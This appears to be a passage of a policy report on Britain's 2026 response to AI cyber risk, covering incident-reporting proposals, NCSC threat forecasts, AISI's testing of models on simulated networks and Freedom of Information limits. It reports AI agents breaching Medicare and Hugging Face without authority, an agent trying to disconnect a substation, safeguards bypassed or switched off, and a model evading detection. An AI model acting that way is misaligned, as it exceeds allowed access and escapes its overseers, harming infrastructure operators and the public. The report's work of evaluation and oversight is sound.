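The incidents of summer 2026 led ministers to consider additions to the Bill on AI. In one incident, an OpenAI agent got into the systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reported Narayan's warning that a similar attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable".

On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that ministers were "considering" how to better protect essential services against AI cyber risks and loss of control. Examples included ways to identify and report near misses, reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and learn from AI incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also mentioned reports of serious incidents and said the government would work out the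 details with parliamentarians, technical experts and affected operators. The government announced an extension of its pilots of AI for defence and began planning for incidents involving agents.

A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but did not. Suppose an electricity company's AI agent tries to disconnect a substation and an engineer stops it. The power stays on, so the company probably has nothing to report under the 2018 regulations. But other companies that use the same agent would want to know, and a regulator that received several such reports might spot a common fault.

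Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks argued that the reporting regime's success would depend on which organisations it covered, which models counted as "frontier" and how it defined an incident. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), she also called for monitoring of agents while they run, because the Medicare breach had taken months to be discovered. Her company sells security products and would gain from such a rule, but the argument is sound, because a 24-hour reporting deadline achieves little if an organisation takes months to notice an incident.

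A week after Narayan's statement, the government tabled its amendment on AI incidents. Telecompaper also reports a commitment to limit international information sharing under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes. That could reassure companies worried about who might receive their incident reports.

In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected to the amendment, arguing that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise companies that refused. A developer could come within the law as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause so late that 26 October was likely to be the only real chance to scrutinise it.

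The complaint about scrutiny is reasonable, since powers over the most capable models deserve more than a day's debate. The claim about scope needs some qualification, because the Bill as introduced leaves regulators to designate critical suppliers one by one. So selling a model to an energy company would not automatically bring a developer within the Bill's scope. Much would depend on the secondary legislation due to follow.

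Smith also worried that regulation would delay access to new models, including those that help defenders find flaws. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no law specifically on frontier models, so the 7% must have had other causes, perhaps data protection law or companies treating Britain and the EU as one market. The EU's higher figure suggests that heavier regulation may cause more delay.

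The table separates the laws in force from the proposals as they stood in late October 2026.

| Measure | Whom it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Organisations that handle personal data | In force |
| NIS Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services and some digital providers | In force |
| Consumer device security law | Makers, importers and sellers of connected products | In force since April 2024 |
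| Wider NIS duties | Data centres, managed service providers and critical suppliers | In the Bill, before the Lords |
| Powers concerning AI incidents | Depends on later regulations | Amendment tabled on 19 October |
| Duty to report AI near misses | Undecided | Under consideration |

Ministers had also floated a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*).

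The EU has gone further than the UK in regulating manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, on a tight timetable (Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). British manufacturers must comply if they sell these products in the EU. The British Bill mainly covers organisations that run services, although the NCSC's secure by design principle puts the burden on manufacturers. An AI company could therefore face a stricter duty to report a flaw in the EU than in the UK.

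### How to find out

Simply comparing breach rates between firms that follow the code and firms that don't would be misleading. Careful firms are more likely to adopt the code, which would make it look more effective than it is. Adopters also keep better logs, so they may detect attacks that other firms miss and appear to suffer more breaches.

A randomised trial would avoid the first problem. The government could recruit firms that already use AI assistants and offer a random half of them free help following the code. A year later, with the firms' consent, testers would send every assistant the same hostile emails and record how many assistants leaked planted data. The testers would not know which group each firm was in. Testing every assistant this way would also avoid the problem with logs.

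If 40% of assistants leaked without help and 30% with it, the researchers would need about 360 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only half the firms that were offered help acted on it, the difference would shrink to five percentage points and each group would need nearly 1,500 firms. A trial that counted real breaches would need about 5,300 firms in each group to detect a fall in the annual rate from 4% to 3%.

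This trial would test guidance combined with free help, which is more than most firms get. Adding a third group that received only a copy of the code would show the effect of publication alone.

Researchers could measure what the law adds by comparing firms just above and just below the Bill's size limit. As introduced, the Bill covers medium-sized and large managed service providers but generally not small ones. Both groups could be given the same security tests before the duties start and again two years later. All of these firms can read the same guidance, and many have the same kinds of customer. If the firms above the limit improved much more, the sceptics would have strong evidence that the legal duty made the difference. If both groups improved about equally, the case for extending the law to smaller firms would be weaker.

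## Intelligence assessment and model testing as ways to measure the threat

How much an organisation should spend on security depends partly on what attackers can do and how likely they are to attack. NCSC analysts estimate both from secret and public reports about attackers, and publish forecasts. AISI researchers instead test AI models by giving them hacking tasks on sealed networks and recording how far the models get. In 2026, the models improved rapidly in these tests for months before anyone saw a matching rise in attacks, which makes the year a good test of both methods.

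### How the NCSC makes a forecast

The NCSC's analysts combine classified intelligence with academic work, public sources and what they learn from companies. They follow the standards of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office oversees how analysis is done across government. Readers see the conclusions but not the evidence. Tech Monitor quoted McFadden as saying of the May 2025 forecast that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", but the published text identified no victims or individual intelligence reports.

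Instead of evidence, readers get probability words, which the NCSC takes from PHIA's "yardstick".

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

An event that the NCSC calls "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten, so one such event doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The NCSC has published too few forecasts on AI for anyone to check whether its "unlikely" events happen that often. Terms like "unlikely" also describe only probability. Analysts might arrive at 80% from excellent intelligence or from thin reports and a good argument, and the NCSC did not say which in its 2024 and 2025 forecasts.

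Public announcements can also omit the probability. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminals or states would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, which leaves a 10–20% chance that they won't. The headline of its press release, *Cyber chief*, described Britain only as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

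### The forecasts of 2024, 2025 and 2026

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mostly by improving techniques that attackers already used. It expected novices to gain most, because a chatbot could write them a convincing fraudulent email without the usual spelling mistakes. It expected AI to give even the most capable states little or no help with moving between machines on a victim's network. The NCSC assumed no breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as a system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, and advised keeping that assumption under review.

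By May 2025 the emphasis had moved from emails to flaws in software. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC judged that AI's most significant contribution would highly likely be in finding and exploiting these flaws. Attackers were already exploiting some within days of their disclosure, and AI would almost certainly shorten that time. But "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely by 2027, so skilled people would still be needed. The NCSC also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

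Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 forecast contain the words "almost certainly". Most of these are fairly safe claims, such as that AI would continue to make parts of an intrusion more efficient. The much bolder judgement about automation appears only in the body of the text.

The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November 2026, extended its forecast to 2028. Alongside its judgement on ransomware, the review said that China, Russia and other states would highly likely be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). In June, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had said that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence think tank RUSI. The stronger wording in November does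 not necessarily show growing confidence, because the forecasts concern different events. A single ransomware attack would be enough to fulfil the November judgement on ransomware, while Horne's forecast requires many attacks.

### How the earlier forecasts turned out

| Judgement | Year | Probability | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | 2024 | Almost certain | Hard to check: nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI |
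| More advanced uses arrive before 2025 | 2024 | Unlikely | Correct, as far as the public record shows |
| Only attackers with money, expertise and good training data make sophisticated use of AI | 2024 | Highly likely | Plausible to 2025, then soon out of date |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws is AI's biggest contribution | 2025 | Highly likely | Correct so far |
| Attackers improve old techniques instead of inventing new ones | 2025 | Highly likely | Correct so far |
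| Criminals get round models' safeguards and sell AI tools as a service | 2025 | Highly likely | Broadly correct |
| Fully automated advanced attacks arrive by 2027 | 2025 | Unlikely | Came early, at least in tests |
| A divide opens between systems that keep up with the threat and those that don't | 2025 | Almost certain | Too vague to check |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers | 2025 | Realistic possibility | Too vague to check |

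The NCSC was right about the kind of attack to expect. Horne said in November 2026 that AI was exposing weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, and had not "invented new ways to attack us". According to Constantin, 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of real accounts.

The forecasts were less accurate about who would be able to use AI well. In 2024 the analysts thought that sophisticated attackers would need quality data to train their own models. They saw a "realistic possibility" that this would matter less as better models spread, and it soon did. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had rented its general-purpose model, Claude, instead of training one, and used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them.

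The most interesting judgement to check is that fully automated "advanced" attacks were unlikely. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The model did 80–90% of the work, but people still took the main decisions, as the NCSC had predicted. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test without any human attacker directing them. This may not count as an "advanced" attack either. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, written for the news site The Record, that the models got in by basic means in most of that summer's incidents. AISI's December results are stronger evidence because the test network was well protected, although it was simulated. A defender of the forecast could therefore say that no criminal or state is publicly known to have carried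 out such an attack, and that "unlikely" meant a chance of about three in ten.

The NCSC could easily have made some of its vague judgements more precise. "Critical systems becoming more vulnerable" could describe almost any outcome, and with a probability of 40–50%, neither outcome would count strongly against the forecast. The NCSC could have named a measure, such as how many operators of essential services have left a known flaw unrepaired for more than a month.

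Incident counts don't help much with the claim about volume. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant, compared with 204 the year before and 89 the year before that. AI improved steadily throughout, so these swings probably have other causes, such as a few flaws in widely used products or a change in how staff classify incidents.

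### How AISI scores a model

AISI has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In the simplest practical tests, called "capture the flag", a model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

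A success rate on its own says little about how hard the tasks are, so AISI also works out a "time horizon". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the steps:

1. Estimate how long each task would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
2. Run the model on every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).
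3. Calculate how long a task can be before the model's chance of success falls below 80%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, had found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

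Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the method almost stopped working. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the researchers could tell that its time horizon was long but could not estimate its length.

Short tasks also leave out much of what makes hacking a company difficult. An attacker has to take dozens of steps across many machines and may have to recover from mistakes. To test this, AISI uses simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and usually gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI records how many steps it completes and how often it completes all 32.

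The average number of steps completed reflects partial progress, which is useful while no model can finish, but it doesn't show why a model stops. AISI has pointed out that a model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be bad at following a long plan.

### The range results of 2026

| Reported | Model | Range | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
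| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In April Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, which simulates an organisation with industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

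The improvement on The Last Ones between April and May, from three successes in ten attempts to six, may have been partly luck, because a model with a true success rate of 45% could easily produce both results. The May results still show that a model could now finish a range that no model had finished before. AISI was testing a later version of the same model, so the results also show that a developer can change what a model can do without announcing a new one.

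Both ranges were easy targets in important ways. Nobody was defending them, they lacked common security tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. In April AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access.

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. It spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The network follows many recommended security practices. AISI had planted a route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one.

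AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December. The model's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated technical fault prevented a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed, which suggests that the network was not simply easy.

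Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of how the model performs on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on others.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives other reasons for caution. The researchers stressed that they had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and there were no active defenders, as in the earlier ranges.

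The lack of defenders may matter most, because a model that gets in but can't hide might fare much worse against an alert security team. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, the model had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, the abilities that Zero Energy mostly tested. Its success rate at evading detection was almost unchanged, at 52% compared with 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because the two testers used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened".

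AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber security. OpenAI gives a model that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second criterion. De Zoete wrote that the testers had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

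### What each method saw in 2026

AISI saw the first clear sign of change. Its February estimate of how quickly AI cyber capabilities were doubling was already a warning, and by May models had beaten both of its existing cyber ranges. In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies called on organisations to act swiftly. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They may have relied on tests as much as on secret intelligence, since AISI had published its results by then.

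For a while, there were good reasons to doubt the scale of the threat. In June the research group Epoch AI reported that some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos, because GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of cyber tests and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. In late September Martin found that software makers had released patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but that attacks had not risen comparably.

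The repairs were evidence that AI was finding flaws in real software as well as in AISI's simulations, though the people reporting those flaws were mostly on the defenders' side. According to Horne, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in October alone.

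On 3 November Horne warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, as reported in The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that on 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in exploitation since September.

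So the rise had begun at about the time The Record reported that there wasn't one, and the NCSC didn't announce it until late November. Delays like this are normal because victims may not discover a break-in for months, many never report it, and analysts need a fair number of cases to distinguish a trend from a brief spike. The annual review didn't help because it covered only the year to 31 August.

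The Five Eyes agencies were right that the rise in attacks was months away. AISI's tests gave earlier warning of it than any count of attacks, about five months ahead counting from the April report. But no one could have predicted from the tests when attackers would act or which tools they would choose. According to the NCSC, the attackers in the autumn combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to better models from illicit resellers. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

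That is some way from an AI taking over a hardened network by itself. When AISI compared open models with the leading closed ones, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on one range as far as step 11 and then stalled. The gap between open and closed models was wider on ranges than on short tasks, though AISI treats the range evidence as weaker because it has fewer ranges than tasks. Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's monitoring, so open models' results are a better guide to what ordinary criminals can do today. Results for the best closed models suggest what those criminals may be able to do once open models catch up.

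### Whether AI helps attackers more

The tests and incident counts do not establish whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that it currently helps attackers more. His reasons concerned the nature of the work and would apply however good the models became.

An attacker's AI can learn by trial and error, because a break-in either works or doesn't and a failed attempt usually has few consequences for the attacker. A defender's AI often lacks such clear feedback. If nothing bad happens after it changes a setting, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop.

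Mistakes also do much more harm to defenders, because they are working on live systems. If the lettings agency lets an AI install security updates and one of them cuts off staff who work from home, the agency has suffered the kind of disruption it was trying to prevent. Chismon suggested that company directors would see little difference between this and an attack, except that they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone". A person therefore has to approve each risky action and answer for it, which slows the defence down.

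Chismon suggested that organisations start using defensive AI for tasks where errors do little harm, such as summarising threat reports, and judge other tasks by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He wrote that making autonomous defence safe enough to rely on was an unsolved problem, so organisations should meanwhile improve their security "the traditional way".

The best reply is in the NCSC's own annual review, published six weeks later. The agency expected that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own the network. They can put sensors in it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour, while an attacker has to work out an unfamiliar system without being noticed. The NCSC added that this advantage "is not a given" and would take investment and direction to realise.

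Defenders can also use the clear feedback that attackers get about whether an attack worked. A software company can let an AI attack a copy of its product, where failed attacks have no consequences and successful ones are obvious, and fix whatever it finds before releasing an update. This probably explains much of the record patching in 2026. A government pilot used a similar method to find hundreds of possible weaknesses in official systems.

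Chismon's argument is much stronger for the next stage, when thousands of organisations have to install the repair. They worry that it will break something, and some run equipment so old that no repair exists. Attackers can also learn from each published repair where the flaw was. If AI helps software makers fix a thousand flaws a month but their customers still take weeks to update, attackers could be better off for a time. The NCSC found in its annual review that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had a repair available, which supports this reading.

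Both may be right, because Chismon was writing about what defenders can do now and the annual review about what they could do. AISI plans ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response, and it could narrow the disagreement by running the same attacking model against an undefended network, one with human defenders and one whose human defenders also have AI. If the defenders with AI stopped many more attacks without breaking the network's ordinary services, that would be strong evidence against Chismon's view.

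### What only one of them can find out

Around the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh wrote that a "major step change" in AI's offensive ability demanded a response from all organisations. A count of attacks could not have supported this claim about what models can do. A week earlier, the NCSC had described attacks that were not novel and that good practice would mostly have stopped. AISI's tests gave the agency grounds for a more urgent message before any victim had suffered the kind of attack Haigh had in mind.

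The main advantage of testing over intelligence is that it can measure a model's abilities before attackers use it. AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release, when there were no attacks for GCHQ to detect. The researchers could repeat the attempted break-in twelve times, measure the cost and compare the result with an older model's on the same network. An intelligence analyst who learns of a successful break-in usually can't tell whether the attacker would have managed it without AI.

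But AISI can test only the models it can get hold of. If a foreign state trained a hacking model in secret, AISI could not test it, though GCHQ might hear about it. Tests also cannot show what a state intends or who carried out an attack, so conclusions about either need other evidence. The NCSC judges that China highly likely intends to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, and that it is the state best placed to do so. Britain and the EU have blamed a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off 500,000 people.

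The NCSC can also find out which weaknesses attackers use. In June Horne said that critical infrastructure had suffered 200 attacks linked to hostile states in the first five months of the year, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. The victims' networks are a better guide to what British organisations' networks look like than anything AISI could invent, so it made sense for the NCSC to review the design of Zero Energy.

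Some questions need both intelligence assessment and model testing. To find out how much AI contributed to the autumn's rise in attacks, the NCSC would have to identify the models attackers used and describe the networks they broke into. AISI could then build similar networks and test those models on them, alongside the automated tools attackers had before. If the older tools did almost as well, AI was probably not the main cause of the rise.

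## What secrecy protects and what it costs

The NCSC publishes its forecasts without most of the evidence behind them, and AISI withholds some of what it learns about models. Both have good reasons for secrecy, but it makes their mistakes harder for outsiders to find. A citizen has a legal right to request documents from the department that runs AISI, but not from GCHQ, which the NCSC is part of.

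### Why agencies keep secrets

Some information loses its value once an adversary knows that Britain has it. If GCHQ explained how it had learned of a foreign agency's new AI hacking tool, that agency would look for the informant or the tapped server, and GCHQ would probably lose that source. Publishing a software flaw before the developer has fixed it helps attackers immediately. Some defences also work less well once attackers understand them. For example, customers trying to copy a company's AI model by querying it could evade detection if they knew how many queries trigger an alert.

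Allies usually share intelligence on condition that the recipient does not release it without their permission. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London made the British government publish seven paragraphs based on American intelligence about the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The White House said this would complicate intelligence sharing. The alliance survived the disclosure, but the NCSC still has reason to be careful because it learns a good deal from the US government.

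### What secrecy costs

Cryptographers normally publish their designs and keep only the key secret, because a design that many experts have failed to break deserves more trust than one that few have seen. AI defences seem to need the same open scrutiny. Nasr and colleagues could expose weaknesses in twelve defences only because the inventors had published their designs. If GCHQ has a secret defence of similar quality, the first outsider to test it properly may be a hostile state.

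Secrecy can also leave other people exposed to a danger that the agencies know about. America's NSA found a flaw in Windows and kept it secret for years so it could use it for hacking. After someone stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts. Secrecy was only part of the cause, because the trusts could have installed the patch in time, but they would have had years to do so if the NSA had told Microsoft earlier.

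Secrecy also makes it hard for Parliament to judge whether the agencies spend money well. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies, criticised how GCHQ had chosen an expensive building in central London for the NCSC's headquarters, but this criticism came in 2020, about four years after the NCSC moved in.

### What the Freedom of Information Act covers

Under the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, anyone can ask a public authority whether it holds certain information and, if it does, receive a copy. Exemptions limit this right. The authority normally has 20 working days to reply.

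The Act covers government departments, but its definition of a department excludes GCHQ, MI5 and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), according to Lexploria's copy of *Privacy International v UK*. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so it is excluded too. It can choose to answer a question, but a citizen who gets no answer cannot appeal under the Act.

The Foreign Office, by contrast, must answer requests, and it may well have emails from GCHQ about LASR. Section 23 of the Act prevents citizens from getting GCHQ's information this way. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that enforces the Act, explains how it works in the ICO's *Section 23*. An official who receives a request has to:

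1. **Look for a link to a security body.** Section 23 applies if GCHQ or another listed body supplied the information, even through somebody else, or if the information "relates to" one of them. Officials can read "relates to" widely. Harmless material counts as well, so a department could withhold a saved copy of GCHQ's public social media posts.
2. **Separate out anything with only a remote link.** In a case about a drone strike in Syria that killed two British citizens, the Upper Tribunal found that part of the Attorney General's advice on whether the strike was lawful fell outside section 23. Other exemptions still kept it secret.
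3. **Withhold the rest.** The official does not need to show that releasing it would do harm, or to weigh the public interest.
4. **Decide whether to admit that the information exists.** If either a yes or a no would reveal something about a security body, the department can refuse to confirm or deny that it holds anything.

The ICO illustrates the last step with a hypothetical request asking the Home Office whether a security body is investigating a "Mr X". If the Home Office says that it holds nothing, Mr X learns that he is not being investigated, which is information about the security body. In a real case, somebody asked the Cabinet Office about press reports that a GCHQ team was working inside the department to advise the prime minister on threats from Covid-19. The Cabinet Office refused to confirm or deny that it held any information, and the ICO's *Decision notice* (2022) upheld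 the refusal.

Section 24 covers other information that a department needs to withhold for national security, but the department must weigh the public interest in releasing it. Citing section 23 alone would reveal that a security body was involved, so a department may cite both sections "in the alternative" without saying which applies. The Upper Tribunal accepted this practice in *FCDO v Information Commissioner, Williams and Others (Sections 23 and 24)* (2021), though it can leave people with very little to argue against. In 2019 the historian Andrew Lownie asked the Foreign Office for files on Guy Burgess, a British diplomat who spied for Russia and fled there in 1951. The Foreign Office admitted having them but refused to release them or say which section it was relying on, according to the Upper Tribunal's *Lownie v Information Commissioner and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development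 Office* (2024).

Anyone who thinks a department has misused section 23 can complain to the ICO and then appeal to a tribunal. The ICO can demand to see the documents, but sometimes it accepts a written explanation from a senior official who has seen them. A minister can sign a certificate stating that the information came from, or relates to, a security body, and the ICO has to treat this as conclusive. Departments have to consider the public interest in releasing section 23 material only when it is held at the National Archives in a historical record, which currently means one more than 20 years old.

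#### AISI and the universities

AISI has no such exclusion. It was part of DSIT, which had to answer requests, as do the departments that took over DSIT's work. The Cabinet Office took on responsibility for AISI in the July reorganisation, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). In late November AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT, so some requests have probably gone to the wrong place.

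AISI can still refuse to release a good deal. Section 23 covers anything that GCHQ sends it, probably including the NCSC's comments on the design of the Zero Energy test network. Other exemptions protect information that a company has given in confidence or whose release would harm the company's commercial interests. The ICO's *Freedom of Information and Cyber Security* also advises authorities to consider whether a reply would point out weaknesses, describe IT systems that someone could attack, or give useful details of past attacks.

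The Act also covers publicly funded universities in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, so Oxford and Queen's University Belfast must answer requests about their work for LASR. They can withhold unfinished research they intend to publish, if releasing it early would do harm and the public interest does not favour release. Section 23 applies to them as well, so Oxford could withhold a problem that GCHQ had described to one of its students. Plexal is a private company and has no duty to reply, but the Act still covers any records it stores for a department.

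### What Parliament and the auditors can see

| Body | What it can see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and Security Committee | Secret material on the agencies' spending, policy and administration, and on some past operations | Reports without the secret passages |
| Select committees | Evidence from ministers, officials and companies, but rarely anything secret | Most hearings, letters and reports |
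| National Audit Office | The accounts of departments and of the agencies | Departments' full accounts, but only a summary for the agencies |

The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. Ministers can refuse to show it particular material, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports if publishing them would harm the agencies' work. In 2025 the committee complained that it had too few staff to do its job. The committee can ask GCHQ how it benefits from LASR, but most of the people LASR pays work in universities and companies, which are not the committee's main concern.

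Select committees see less secret material, but they publish more of their work. In September 2026, Onwurah wrote to the AI minister on behalf of the House of Commons science committee. She asked for a reply within two weeks and said she intended to publish both her letter and his reply. If a minister's reply is vague, publishing it lets everyone see that.

The National Audit Office (NAO), which checks how departments spend public money, audits in full the single budget that MI5, MI6 and GCHQ share. The public sees only a summary, in which a project the size of LASR would not show up. The NAO can also choose to look at GCHQ more closely. In 2003 it reported that GCHQ's estimate for moving its computers to a new headquarters had at one point risen from about £20 million to £450 million.

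LASR's £8.22 million comes from the Integrated Security Fund, so the National Audit Office (NAO) could trace it without going through the intelligence budget. But that is a very small sum by the NAO's standards, and the NAO is more likely to examine the whole fund. In 2017 a joint committee of MPs and peers complained that ministers had given it too little information to scrutinise the fund's predecessor, a much larger programme than LASR.

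### One request, four routes

Suppose a citizen wants to know how much LASR has spent each year, on what, and what it has found.

A citizen seeking information about LASR could write to the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ and is listed as a LASR partner. The NCSC can reply that the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it, and perhaps recommend LASR's website. The citizen would probably learn nothing that isn't already public.

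DSIT was a partner in LASR, but its successors are unlikely to have the full accounts. The request should go to the Foreign Office, which leads the programme and could probably release the yearly totals and the grants to universities. The Foreign Office would struggle to justify refusing to confirm whether it holds any information, because ministers have publicly named GCHQ as a partner.

The breakdown of the £8.22 million is harder to obtain. Suppose the Foreign Office has a spreadsheet that divides it between the universities, Plexal and GCHQ. The department could withhold GCHQ's share under section 23 and release the other figures. But if the others came to £7 million, anyone could work out that GCHQ had received £1.22 million, so officials might try to withhold one of the other figures too. A citizen would do better to ask for each university's grant separately from the total.

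A request for "everything LASR has found" would probably be refused as too costly to answer. A central department can refuse if finding the information would take more than 24 hours of work, and a university can refuse if it would take more than 18. The citizen could instead ask for LASR's annual reviews. The security fund's predecessor published reviews of many of its programmes, so the Foreign Office may well hold similar reviews of LASR.

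Oxford could disclose how much money it had received from LASR, how many students the money supported and the titles of their projects. It would probably withhold students' names and unfinished results. Oxford also normally requires doctoral students to deposit their theses, though a student can ask to delay public access. The university is probably a citizen's best source of findings, but they may not be available until about 2029.

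A citizen can ask an MP to put a written question to a minister, who usually replies within a week or two. In December 2024 an MP asked whether LASR would be ready in time to inform a review of defence policy. Doughty replied for the Foreign Office that LASR had "only just started its work". The next month Vallance was asked in the House of Lords what LASR could offer the public and private sectors. He described AISI's cooperation with it but gave no figures or findings.

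Narrower questions are more likely to be answered. Jarvis (2026), in *UK Integrated Security Fund*, confirmed that the same fund's portfolio on gender and national security had received £4.85 million for 2025–26. An MP could ask the Cabinet Office for LASR's allocation in the same way. A minister can refuse on grounds of security or cost, and the MP cannot appeal, but the refusal would be on the public record and the MP could ask again.

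A citizen might get a yearly total, the amounts granted to universities and a list of projects. These would show who received the money, but not whether LASR had made anything more secure.

### How GCHQ decides whether to disclose a flaw

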